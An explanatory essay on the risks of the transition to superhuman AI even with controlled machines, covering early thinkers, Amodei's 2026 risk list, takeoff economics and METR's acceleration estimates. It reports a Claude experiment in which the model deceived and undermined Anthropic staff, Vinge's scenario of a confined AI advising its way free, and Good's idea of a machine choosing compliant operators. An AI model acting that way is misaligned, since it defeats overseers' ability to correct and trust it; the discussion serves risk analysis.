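# The dangerous transition from subhuman to superhuman machine intelligence, even when the machines are controlled

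## What is the transition period, and what does it mean for machines to be controlled?

The transition from subhuman to superhuman machine intelligence begins when machines do a large share of skilled intellectual work and ends when they far exceed people at nearly all of it. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers have discussed such a transition since the middle of the twentieth century, and the heads of companies that build the machines now discuss it too. Most of the worry has been about misalignment, which is when a machine pursues aims its operators did not intend. But even if nobody ever built a misaligned machine, people and states might use very capable and fast-improving machines that obey them to do enormous damage before laws and defences caught up.

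### Why there is no single crossing date

A machine is subhuman at a kind of task if it does the task worse than a capable human professional, human-level if it does it about as well, and superhuman if it does it much better. Older texts often use "transhuman" instead of "superhuman". These terms apply to particular tasks because machines surpass people at different tasks in different years, sometimes decades apart. Computers were superhuman at arithmetic by the 1950s. In *What is the Singularity?*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) noted that chess programs could play better than almost all people, though the world champion did not lose a match to a computer until 1997.

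Few people would have guessed the order in which machines overtook humans at different tasks. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recalled in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that three years earlier AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic problems and could barely write a line of code. Computers had been superhuman at sums for seventy years, but the AI programs running on them still failed at children's word problems. By the time he wrote, some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI, and models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems in mathematics. Before the end of 2026, models had progressed in mathematics far beyond what he described.

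Software also shows that people may not use a machine for a task until years after it becomes capable of doing it. In early 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the forecast largely right for Anthropic, where Claude had written almost all of a new product called Cowork. In most other businesses, AI's share of the code was about 20% to 40%, up from practically nothing three years before. Observers at Anthropic and at an ordinary bank would therefore have had good reason to date the crossing differently.

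The transition period therefore begins gradually. A reasonable sign that it has begun is machines doing a large share of the work in several skilled fields, since success in a single field, such as chess, changed very little outside it. Nobody has defined how large the share must be, and any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. The end is also imprecise, because "nearly all" allows exceptions. The definition covers only intellectual work, so the period could end while machines still could not lay bricks and bricklayers still had jobs.

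Vinge's distinction between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity helps define the end of the transition. A weakly superhuman mind is of roughly human quality but runs much faster than ours, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. A machine could be weakly superhuman at most office work while the transition was still under way. Researchers disagree about whether the whole transition might take months or decades. This is part of the dispute about "takeoff", the course and speed of the rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability.

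### The first statements of the idea

The worry that machines could cause harm even while obeying people dates back at least to Alan Turing (1951), who raised it in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May of that year. He said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep the machines "in a subservient position", perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species ...". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage as one of the origins of the idea of superintelligence. Turing had only a mild harm in mind, wounded pride, but he reasoned in the same way as those who make the modern claim, by assuming that the machines stay subservient and considering what would still be wrong.

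Turing gave another talk the same year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He expected machine thinking, once it had started, to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make,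 provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

A writer for Gizmodo complained that people who quote the passage almost always leave out Good's proviso, and the web page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops the sentence just before it. The proviso is odd because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which only works if it is already fairly cooperative. The same writer noted that the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that human survival depends on building such a machine early, is also left out. Good thought somebody would probably build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

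Rivalry between states entered the discussion almost at once. The timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes a warning published in 1966 by a writer named Cade. He argued that any nation which built a superhuman machine would want to use it fully, which meant letting it make major policy decisions. Other nations would then have to hand their own affairs to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by the nations that had. In Cade's account, the danger comes from governments' fear of each other and does not require the machines to rebel.

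Vinge gave the idea its best-known form. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity", a point past which existing models of human affairs stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He admired Good's account of the runaway but thought Good had not followed it through, because such a machine would not be a human tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that if you were locked in your house, and your masters outside thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He also doubted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less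 able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

That second argument is about people rather than machines, and it recurs often in later writing. So does a remark that Vinge borrowed from Drexler, who had made it about nanotechnology: governments with such powerful technology might decide that they no longer need citizens. Drexler seems to have meant it partly as a joke, but it could come true without any machine disobeying.

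### What "controlled" means

A machine is controlled if it does what its operators intend and they can correct or stop it. This is true regardless of who the operators are or what they want.

In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, which lukeprog also lists, robots operate under a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They end up interfering with every part of human life and lobotomising those who resist. The robots arguably follow their directive to the letter, but they are not controlled in the present sense because nobody intended this outcome.

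Controlling a machine also requires operators who are able and willing to switch it off. Good pointed out in 1970 that a clever machine could recommend who should be appointed to operate it, advise paying them well, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs.

Control is a relation between a machine and the people who control it, whether or not their aims are decent. The same model can be under perfect control in a hospital or in a terrorist's flat. "Controlled" is therefore a much weaker word than "safe", and using the two interchangeably causes a good deal of confusion.

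Controlling a machine is also different from giving it good values of its own. I. J. Good recommended values in 1959, when he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", and control in 1965, when he asked for docility. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the orders are good, but a machine with good values might refuse a bad order, while a fully controlled one would not.

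Amodei reports an experiment in which researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees when they gave it instructions, apparently on the view that one should work against evil people. Some readers might have approved if the data had been true. By the definition above, however, the model was out of control, because it acted on something like a moral judgement, which rested on false information. A machine with values of its own offers some protection against wicked operators but very little against its own mistakes, and the reverse is true of a controlled machine.

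Real products mix the two. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which consists mostly of broad principles and values but includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. If Claude refuses a customer who asks for such help, it is under the developer's control but not the customer's. Whether a machine is controlled therefore depends on who counts as its operators. The argument below needs the strict case, in which the operators are whoever has the final say over the machine, and the machine does what they want even if what they want is appalling.

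Control may also hold for one developer and fail for another. Amodei concedes that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices. A developer can also give its control away by publishing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Each person who downloads the model becomes an operator, so it might do exactly as it is told and still take instructions from several thousand people. The company can no longer correct or stop the copies.

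### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei's January 2026 essay is the clearest recent attempt to separate the dangers of disobedient machines from the other dangers. He begins by defining "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It could use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and could carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. It would have no body, but could run robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies at once, separately or as a team, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". On the scale used here, that is late in the transition period or just past its end.

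The essay then imagines that a literal country of this kind appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any living scientist or statesman. This country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. (The essay is a bit loose about speed, since a few words earlier it describes the machines as operating hundreds of times faster than people.) The reader's task is to decide what should worry the national security adviser of a major state in this situation.

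Amodei lists five kinds of risk:

1. **Autonomy.** The country may have hostile intentions of its own, and may be strong enough to dominate the world.
2. **Misuse for destruction.** The country follows instructions, and terrorists or other rogue actors use some of its inhabitants to kill on a scale they could never have managed alone.
3. **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator or a rogue company built the country and controls it, and uses it to gain power over everyone else.
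4. **Economic disruption.** The country trades peacefully, but is so productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth to an extreme degree.
5. **Indirect effects.** The new technology changes the world so quickly that some of the changes are destabilising in themselves.

If the country follows instructions, there is no autonomy risk. Amodei assumes this in his misuse questions, where he asks the reader to suppose that the inhabitants are "essentially a country of mercenaries". Misuse for destruction remains a risk because it requires only a malicious customer. A seizure of power also remains a risk, and obedience may even make it worse, since a would-be dictator wants soldiers who never refuse. Economic disruption remains because it results from cheap and excellent work, which is what customers pay for. The indirect effects remain too. Amodei imagines a century of scientific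 and economic progress compressed into a decade, and there is no reason to expect that progress to be easier to absorb because the machines that produced it were obedient.

Control does not completely remove even the autonomy risk. Amodei asks both what the country wants and whether it could conquer the world. Obedience settles the first question, but the ability to conquer remains and now belongs to whoever gives the orders. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long critique of the essay, that if a thing can take over and you can control it, then you can take over too.

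Mowshowitz accepts most of the list but thinks the picture is too static. He argues that a country of geniuses would immediately start building better geniuses, along with robots and more efficient computing, so asking how the world would cope with it over a period of years is mostly the wrong question. He also expects wealth and influence to pass to the machines, not just to a few rich people. He disagrees partly about speed, and partly because he doubts that anyone could control such a country for long. The thought experiment does describe a single moment in a continuing process, and a real country of geniuses would not appear overnight at full size. But its only purpose here is to sort the risks, and a static picture is good enough for that.

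There are other reasons for caution about the essay. Kahn observes that Amodei had been giving most of these warnings for years, and that the remedies suit Anthropic commercially because it sells itself on safety, though he does not accuse Amodei of insincerity. Amodei himself allows that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines and that some or all of the risks may never materialise. The risks could also be grouped differently. Amodei's list has no separate heading for war between states, or for the mistakes that well-meaning people make because they think they have no time.

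### The claim as an argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the claim that the transition is dangerous even with controlled machines goes like this:

1. Machines will pass from subhuman to far superhuman at nearly all skilled intellectual work, and will do so over years and not over generations.
2. Throughout the passage, every machine does what its operators intend, and they can correct or stop it.
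3. Control does not improve the operators. Some will want to destroy or to dominate, and many more will do harm without wishing to, because they are in a hurry, afraid of a rival or trying to save on wages.
4. The machines will increase what all these people can do faster than laws, defences and institutions can adjust.
5. Some of the resulting harm would be very large, and some of it would amount to lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that people could hardly undo afterwards.

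*Therefore the transition period is dangerous even if every machine is controlled.*

The premise that the machines are controlled is an assumption, not a forecast. Many people, including Vinge, think it is false. Assuming control gives the optimist the most favourable case. If the transition is dangerous even then, making machines obedient would not be enough to make it safe.

Hardly anyone disputes that some operators will have bad aims. The premise about adjustment is much easier to dispute, and the argument depends mostly on it. Amodei defends it elsewhere by comparing timescales. The US Congress may need several years to pass a law, and in that time AI could grow from a toy into what he calls a "country of geniuses". One objection is that defenders and lawmakers will also have obedient machines, which may speed up the adjustment as much as the harm. If they do, the argument fails at this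 premise, however fast the machines improve.

Some people hold the stronger view that the transition is more dangerous than the time before or after it. To establish that, one would have to show not only the five premises but also that the danger falls once the transition is over, and that putting off building the machines would not carry risks just as great. Good took the opposite view on the second point in his opening sentence.

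## How quickly could machines pass from below human ability to far above it?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considered takeoffs lasting days, years or centuries, and offered a simple ratio to show what decides between them:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance met

Effort is the skilled work that goes into making a system more capable, weighted by its quality. Resistance is the amount of such work that one more step of improvement takes. (Bostrom calls these "optimization power" and "recalcitrance".) While people do the work, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire them. Once machines do most of it, effort grows with the machines' own ability, and how fast that ability grows depends on resistance. If resistance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If resistance falls, ability grows faster than that. If resistance rises exactly as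 fast as ability, improvement continues at a steady pace, because the machines' gains only offset the greater difficulty of the problems.

The ratio is little more than a definition, so it cannot be wrong, but nobody can use it to make predictions until we know how resistance behaves.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) later set out both positions. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought any single AI would be insignificant beside an economy of seven billion people, so machines would speed up the whole world more or less together. Hanson still expected rapid growth, with the world economy coming to double in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky thought one system could pull ahead of everyone else by rewriting its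 own software and acquiring more hardware. He argued partly from evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken for the step before. Neither man had a measurement of how hard further progress in AI would be, and they did not reach agreement.

### The software loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to replace the idea of resistance with a measurable quantity. They looked at the quickest way AI could improve AI, through software alone: better training methods, better data, and better ways of running a finished model. None of this requires new chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which then find further gains.

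Whether this process speeds up or dies away depends on r, the returns to software research. r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose a field has put 10,000 researcher-years into its software so far. Another 10,000 will make the software twice as efficient if r is 1, and four times as efficient if r is 2.

If AI does all of the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many researchers. But ideas also get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency requires multiplying the total of all past research by 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before it. Twice as many researchers do this work, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the previous doubling. When r = 1, the work and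 the workforce grow equally fast and the doublings come at a constant pace, which is Bostrom's case of constant resistance. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, and progress accelerates without new hardware or human help.

If the first doubling takes six months, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for all doublings |
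|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 35% longer | 59 months | 27 years | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 30 months | 5 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | about 11% shorter | 24 months | 38 months | about 55 months |
| 2 | about 29% shorter | 17 months | just under 20 months | just over 20 months |

The last column looks absurd because, when r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so regularly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives r > 1 as the exact condition for this. No real software will become infinitely efficient, because any calculation needs some minimum number of steps. Researchers also use up the easy gains. For example, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that removing duplicated text from training data helped a good deal but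 can't be done twice. And research takes time however many researchers there are. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remark that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work that began OpenAI's GPT models, could not produce infinite progress in five minutes. They would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. So the series describes the early part of a takeoff at best, and nobody knows how many doublings there will be before these limits slow progress.

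*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet among those who think diminishing returns or more basic constraints rule out a rapid runaway. Yudkowsky had described an extreme version of this view, though he did not believe it. On many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing. If intelligence is like that, a million copies of the great mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one copy, hardly enough to justify the electricity needed to run them.

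The table shows that the first few doublings take similar times whether r is above or below 1, although much of the debate treats r = 1 as a sharp threshold. The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as r. If a sudden supply of automated researchers cut it from six months to one, every time in the table would shrink to a sixth. An r below 1 rules out runaway growth, but even at r = 0.7, software would then become 32 times as efficient in about ten months.

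Efficiency is also different from ability, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency would not show how far above human ability the machines were. The calculation measures progress by how many automated researchers the chips can run, so twice as many counts as twice as good. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled to write a coherent page, would arguably change very little. If smarter researchers are worth far more than additional ones, the true r could be higher than the estimates. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

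### What the estimates of r are worth

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. (When effort grows at a steady rate, total past effort grows at that rate too.) Eth and Davidson did this for several fields of AI software and got values between 1 and 4. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden settled on 1.2, based mostly on computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues had estimated 0.83 for computer chess in 2024. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, published the newest figure in October 2026 alongside the others.

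| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1 to 4 | several fields of AI |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | cost of running and training AI |

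In Tadepalli's calculation, the computing needed to get a given result from AI has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of the leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold. That is roughly 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.24 doublings of effort, or about 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort. With this ratio in the worked example, each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the last, and the series takes eleven years to converge. This is technically an explosion, but for the first few years one could easily mistake it for steady progress.

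All of these figures rest on poor data, and the people who produced them are fairly open about it. Ho and Whitfill, for instance, measured research effort on language models by counting published papers on language processing. But the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision, and the count misses such contributions from other fields. When they used OpenAI's staff and computing budget instead, r came out just under 1. That measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI's staff also read. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would push r up again.

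The measure of software progress may be even less reliable than the measure of effort. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Most of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better data, and much of the rest may come from a handful of changes that help only when developers train models on ever more computing power. If so, the historical record overstates what software research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips, which is what the software loop assumes.

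The central estimates run from 0.8 to 1.9, and their errors are larger than their distance from the threshold of 1. The data therefore seem neither to rule out an accelerating software loop nor to establish one.

### Slower loops through chips, factories and robots

Hardware would improve too, because AI can help design better chips, which can then run more AI. This loop is slower than the software loop because each new design takes months to manufacture and then has to be installed. Producing more chips is slower still. AI can help plan factories and improve their output, and the profits from AI can pay for new ones, but a chip factory takes years to build and needs machinery from suppliers that are short of capacity.

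Robots would complete the widest feedback loop by building factories, mines, power stations and more robots. The result could be a rapid and sustained acceleration of industrial growth, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls an "industrial explosion". The paper also gives a rough idea of why physical work matters to technology in general. About 70% of research and development spending goes on labour. If one takes that share as the weight of thinking in research, a hundredfold increase in thinking alone would raise total research effort only about 25-fold.

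Yudkowsky uses an example from nuclear physics to show how fast and slow feedback loops combine. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Without these late neutrons, the average would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

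Yudkowsky used "prompt critical" for an AI that can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, though he did not mean the nuclear comparison as an argument by analogy. Software gains are like the neutrons released immediately, and hardware gains are like those released later. If r is a little below 1, the software loop alone dies out, but growth in chips could still push the whole process past the threshold. Progress would then accelerate about as fast as people and robots can construct buildings. Because hardware growth could have this effect, Epoch AI describes the assumption of fixed hardware as conservative.

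How the loops follow one another is also disputed. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) begins by quoting the bullish view that robotics may well lag, but once models can automate AI research, "that's enough". The automated researchers would then solve robotics and everything else. This view assumes that the software loop gets a long way before it needs anything from the physical world.

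### Do experiments need too much computing power?

The most serious objection to the software loop is that experiments require computing power. AI researchers find out what works by training and testing models, so a million brilliant automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists use the "elasticity of substitution" to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of one input limits output no matter how much there is of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, the research group that published Eth and Davidson's report, calculates the limits for AI research, giving labour and computing equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited superhuman researchers could make software progress at most twice as fast as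 today. The limit rises to about six times at an elasticity of about 0.7, a common estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. It is 32 times at 0.83, and there is no limit at 1. Some writers at Epoch AI used the manufacturing figure to argue that any software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought replies that the manufacturing data come from firms whose ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas the software loop would change it by many factors of ten. The data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise their work around whatever has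 become plentiful, which automated researchers might do in days. Forethought also finds the implied limits implausibly low. With unlimited talent, a laboratory could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the bad ones early and tune every part of the system, options that have no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

That last reply is mostly intuition, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept the low limits. A better reply is that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments grows along with the workforce instead of staying fixed. The sceptic then answers that researchers need to try ideas out on models nearly as large as the best ones, and that better software does not increase the number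 of those experiments, because the best models grow too.

Forethought responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough chips to run has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of chips. Yet software progress did not slow down. This is a decent point, but a limited one, because the laboratories also hired many researchers in those years and their computing power kept growing. If Epoch AI is right that much of the measured progress appears only at larger scale, a decade of rapid hardware growth is weak evidence about what would happen if hardware stopped growing.

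Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper in that period, while researchers became more expensive. If the laboratories responded by buying far more computing for each member of staff, that suggests one can substitute for the other. The elasticity was 2.58 when they used raw computing power as the input, which means that labour replaces computing easily. It was −0.10 when they used the number of near-frontier experiments instead. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

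In their model, whether a software explosion is plausible depends mostly on which of these is correct. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion is plausible. Below 1, it could happen only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved, in which case a constant number of human researchers could have set one off without any AI. Whitfill and Wu do not say which version to believe, and their data are hardly good enough to decide. They had no figures for how much computing each laboratory spent on research, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that the ratio of research to training was one to three at every laboratory in every year. In the second version, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

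Even an elasticity of exactly 1, where no hard limit exists, would weaken the software loop. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of the laboratories' research spending goes on computing. If computing power stays fixed while labour grows, we have to divide r by three. Their central estimates of r then fall from 1.89 and 1.26 to 0.63 and 0.42, and only the top of the range for language models stays above 1. This division is right only if better software does not reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If it does, both inputs grow and r recovers most of the loss. Both calculations therefore lead to the same practical question of whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones.

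After allowing for all this, Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, a range based on one author's judgement rather than a model. Forethought defines an explosion as effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. It expects bottlenecks to matter little at first and a great deal later. That is plausible under its assumptions, because with an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, bottlenecks have little effect until the automated workforce is several thousand times as large as the human one.

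### Does training take too long?

Training a frontier model takes months. If models do the research, each generation has to train the next from scratch, and each run takes three months, there can be at most four generations a year, however clever the models are.

The usual answer is that a developer can use efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose that each generation makes training four times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of two to train a more capable model and the other factor of two to finish in half the time. The runs would then take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, and the whole sequence would fit into six months. But each new model would be less of an advance than it might have been. Training time therefore still slows the loop, especially at the start, when the runs are long.

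Adding chips can shorten training only so far, because training proceeds in steps that each depend on the last. But developers can also improve a model without starting again, by training it further or giving it better tools and procedures. It is unclear how far these improvements can go before someone has to train a new model. Training time looks like a good reason to doubt a takeoff of days, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt one of a year or two.

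### Does the least automated task set the pace?

Economists tend to raise a more general objection, often called "weak links". Research consists of many different tasks that depend on one another. If AI becomes a thousand times better at writing code but people still have to decide which results to trust, those decisions take up nearly all the time, and further gains in coding barely speed up the research. This is a form of the Baumol effect, in which the parts of an economy that improve most slowly come to dominate its costs.

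How much partial automation speeds up research depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions and AI does nine tenths of the work, people can move to the remaining tenth and research goes at most ten times as fast. If AI does 99%, the limit is a hundredfold. The limits are much higher if tasks can partly substitute for one another. At the elasticity of substitution of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, automating nine tenths of the tasks could raise research output more than 300-fold, given enough automated researchers.

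Eth and Davidson assume away weak links by starting their calculation when AI already does all of the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over quite everything. He finds that an explosion then requires two things. AI must become more efficient at the tasks it can do, which is the condition r > 1 again, and it must keep taking over the remaining tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck. Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the weak links still limit progress, and taking over more tasks without those gains spreads the same chips over more and more work.

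For the second condition, he uses measurements by the evaluator METR of how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete with a 50% chance of success. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From this rate and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He attributes slightly less than half of the growth to software and the rest to computing power, which gives a return of 3.45, where the condition requires 1. On these figures, the weak links are being automated quite quickly.

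METR's tests, 96 tasks in software and research, may reveal little about the work that would actually slow a laboratory down. The method measures a task's difficulty only by its length, which doesn't suit short tasks that require good taste or a signature from someone legally responsible. Still, even if some tasks always stay with people, the limit they set may be very far off, and research could speed up enormously before reaching it.

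Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities from the ranges in the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. If anything, the figure is too high, because the model leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments and training. Efficiency was the only obstacle in 37% of the simulations, and weak links were the only obstacle in 7%.

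The outcome depended most on how fast AI software is currently becoming more efficient. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

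## Has the transition begun, and how fast is it moving?

By the autumn of 2026 the transition had begun in at least one field, AI development. Infobae (2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that each Anthropic engineer was also contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Writing code is only part of AI research, but Anthropic also estimated, in a September post on the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of all its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the exact percentage may be unreliable, though the ratings would have to be very generous to show such a steep rise if there had been none.

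Mathematics, and software more generally, probably also meet the test of machines doing a large share of the work, but most office work probably doesn't yet. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcast host who expects superintelligence by 2030, responds to a reader called Jim, who uses AI at work every day and wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel partly agrees. He says current models lack some basic ability to learn, which makes them less productive.

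### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders have mostly had to guess how fast AI is improving inside the companies that build it. The main exception is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the evaluator METR published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

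METR's access was limited. It saw scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company but declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

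Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since, and compared the slopes.

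| METR's estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval in the second row makes the result look more certain than it is. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives the range in the third row, and a value of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

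METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores, in which case some of the acceleration would reflect only their low starting point. The other is that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which would exaggerate any later increase. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

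METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Brinsa reports another researcher's account that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so researchers skipped some experiments, and that they now try many more. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

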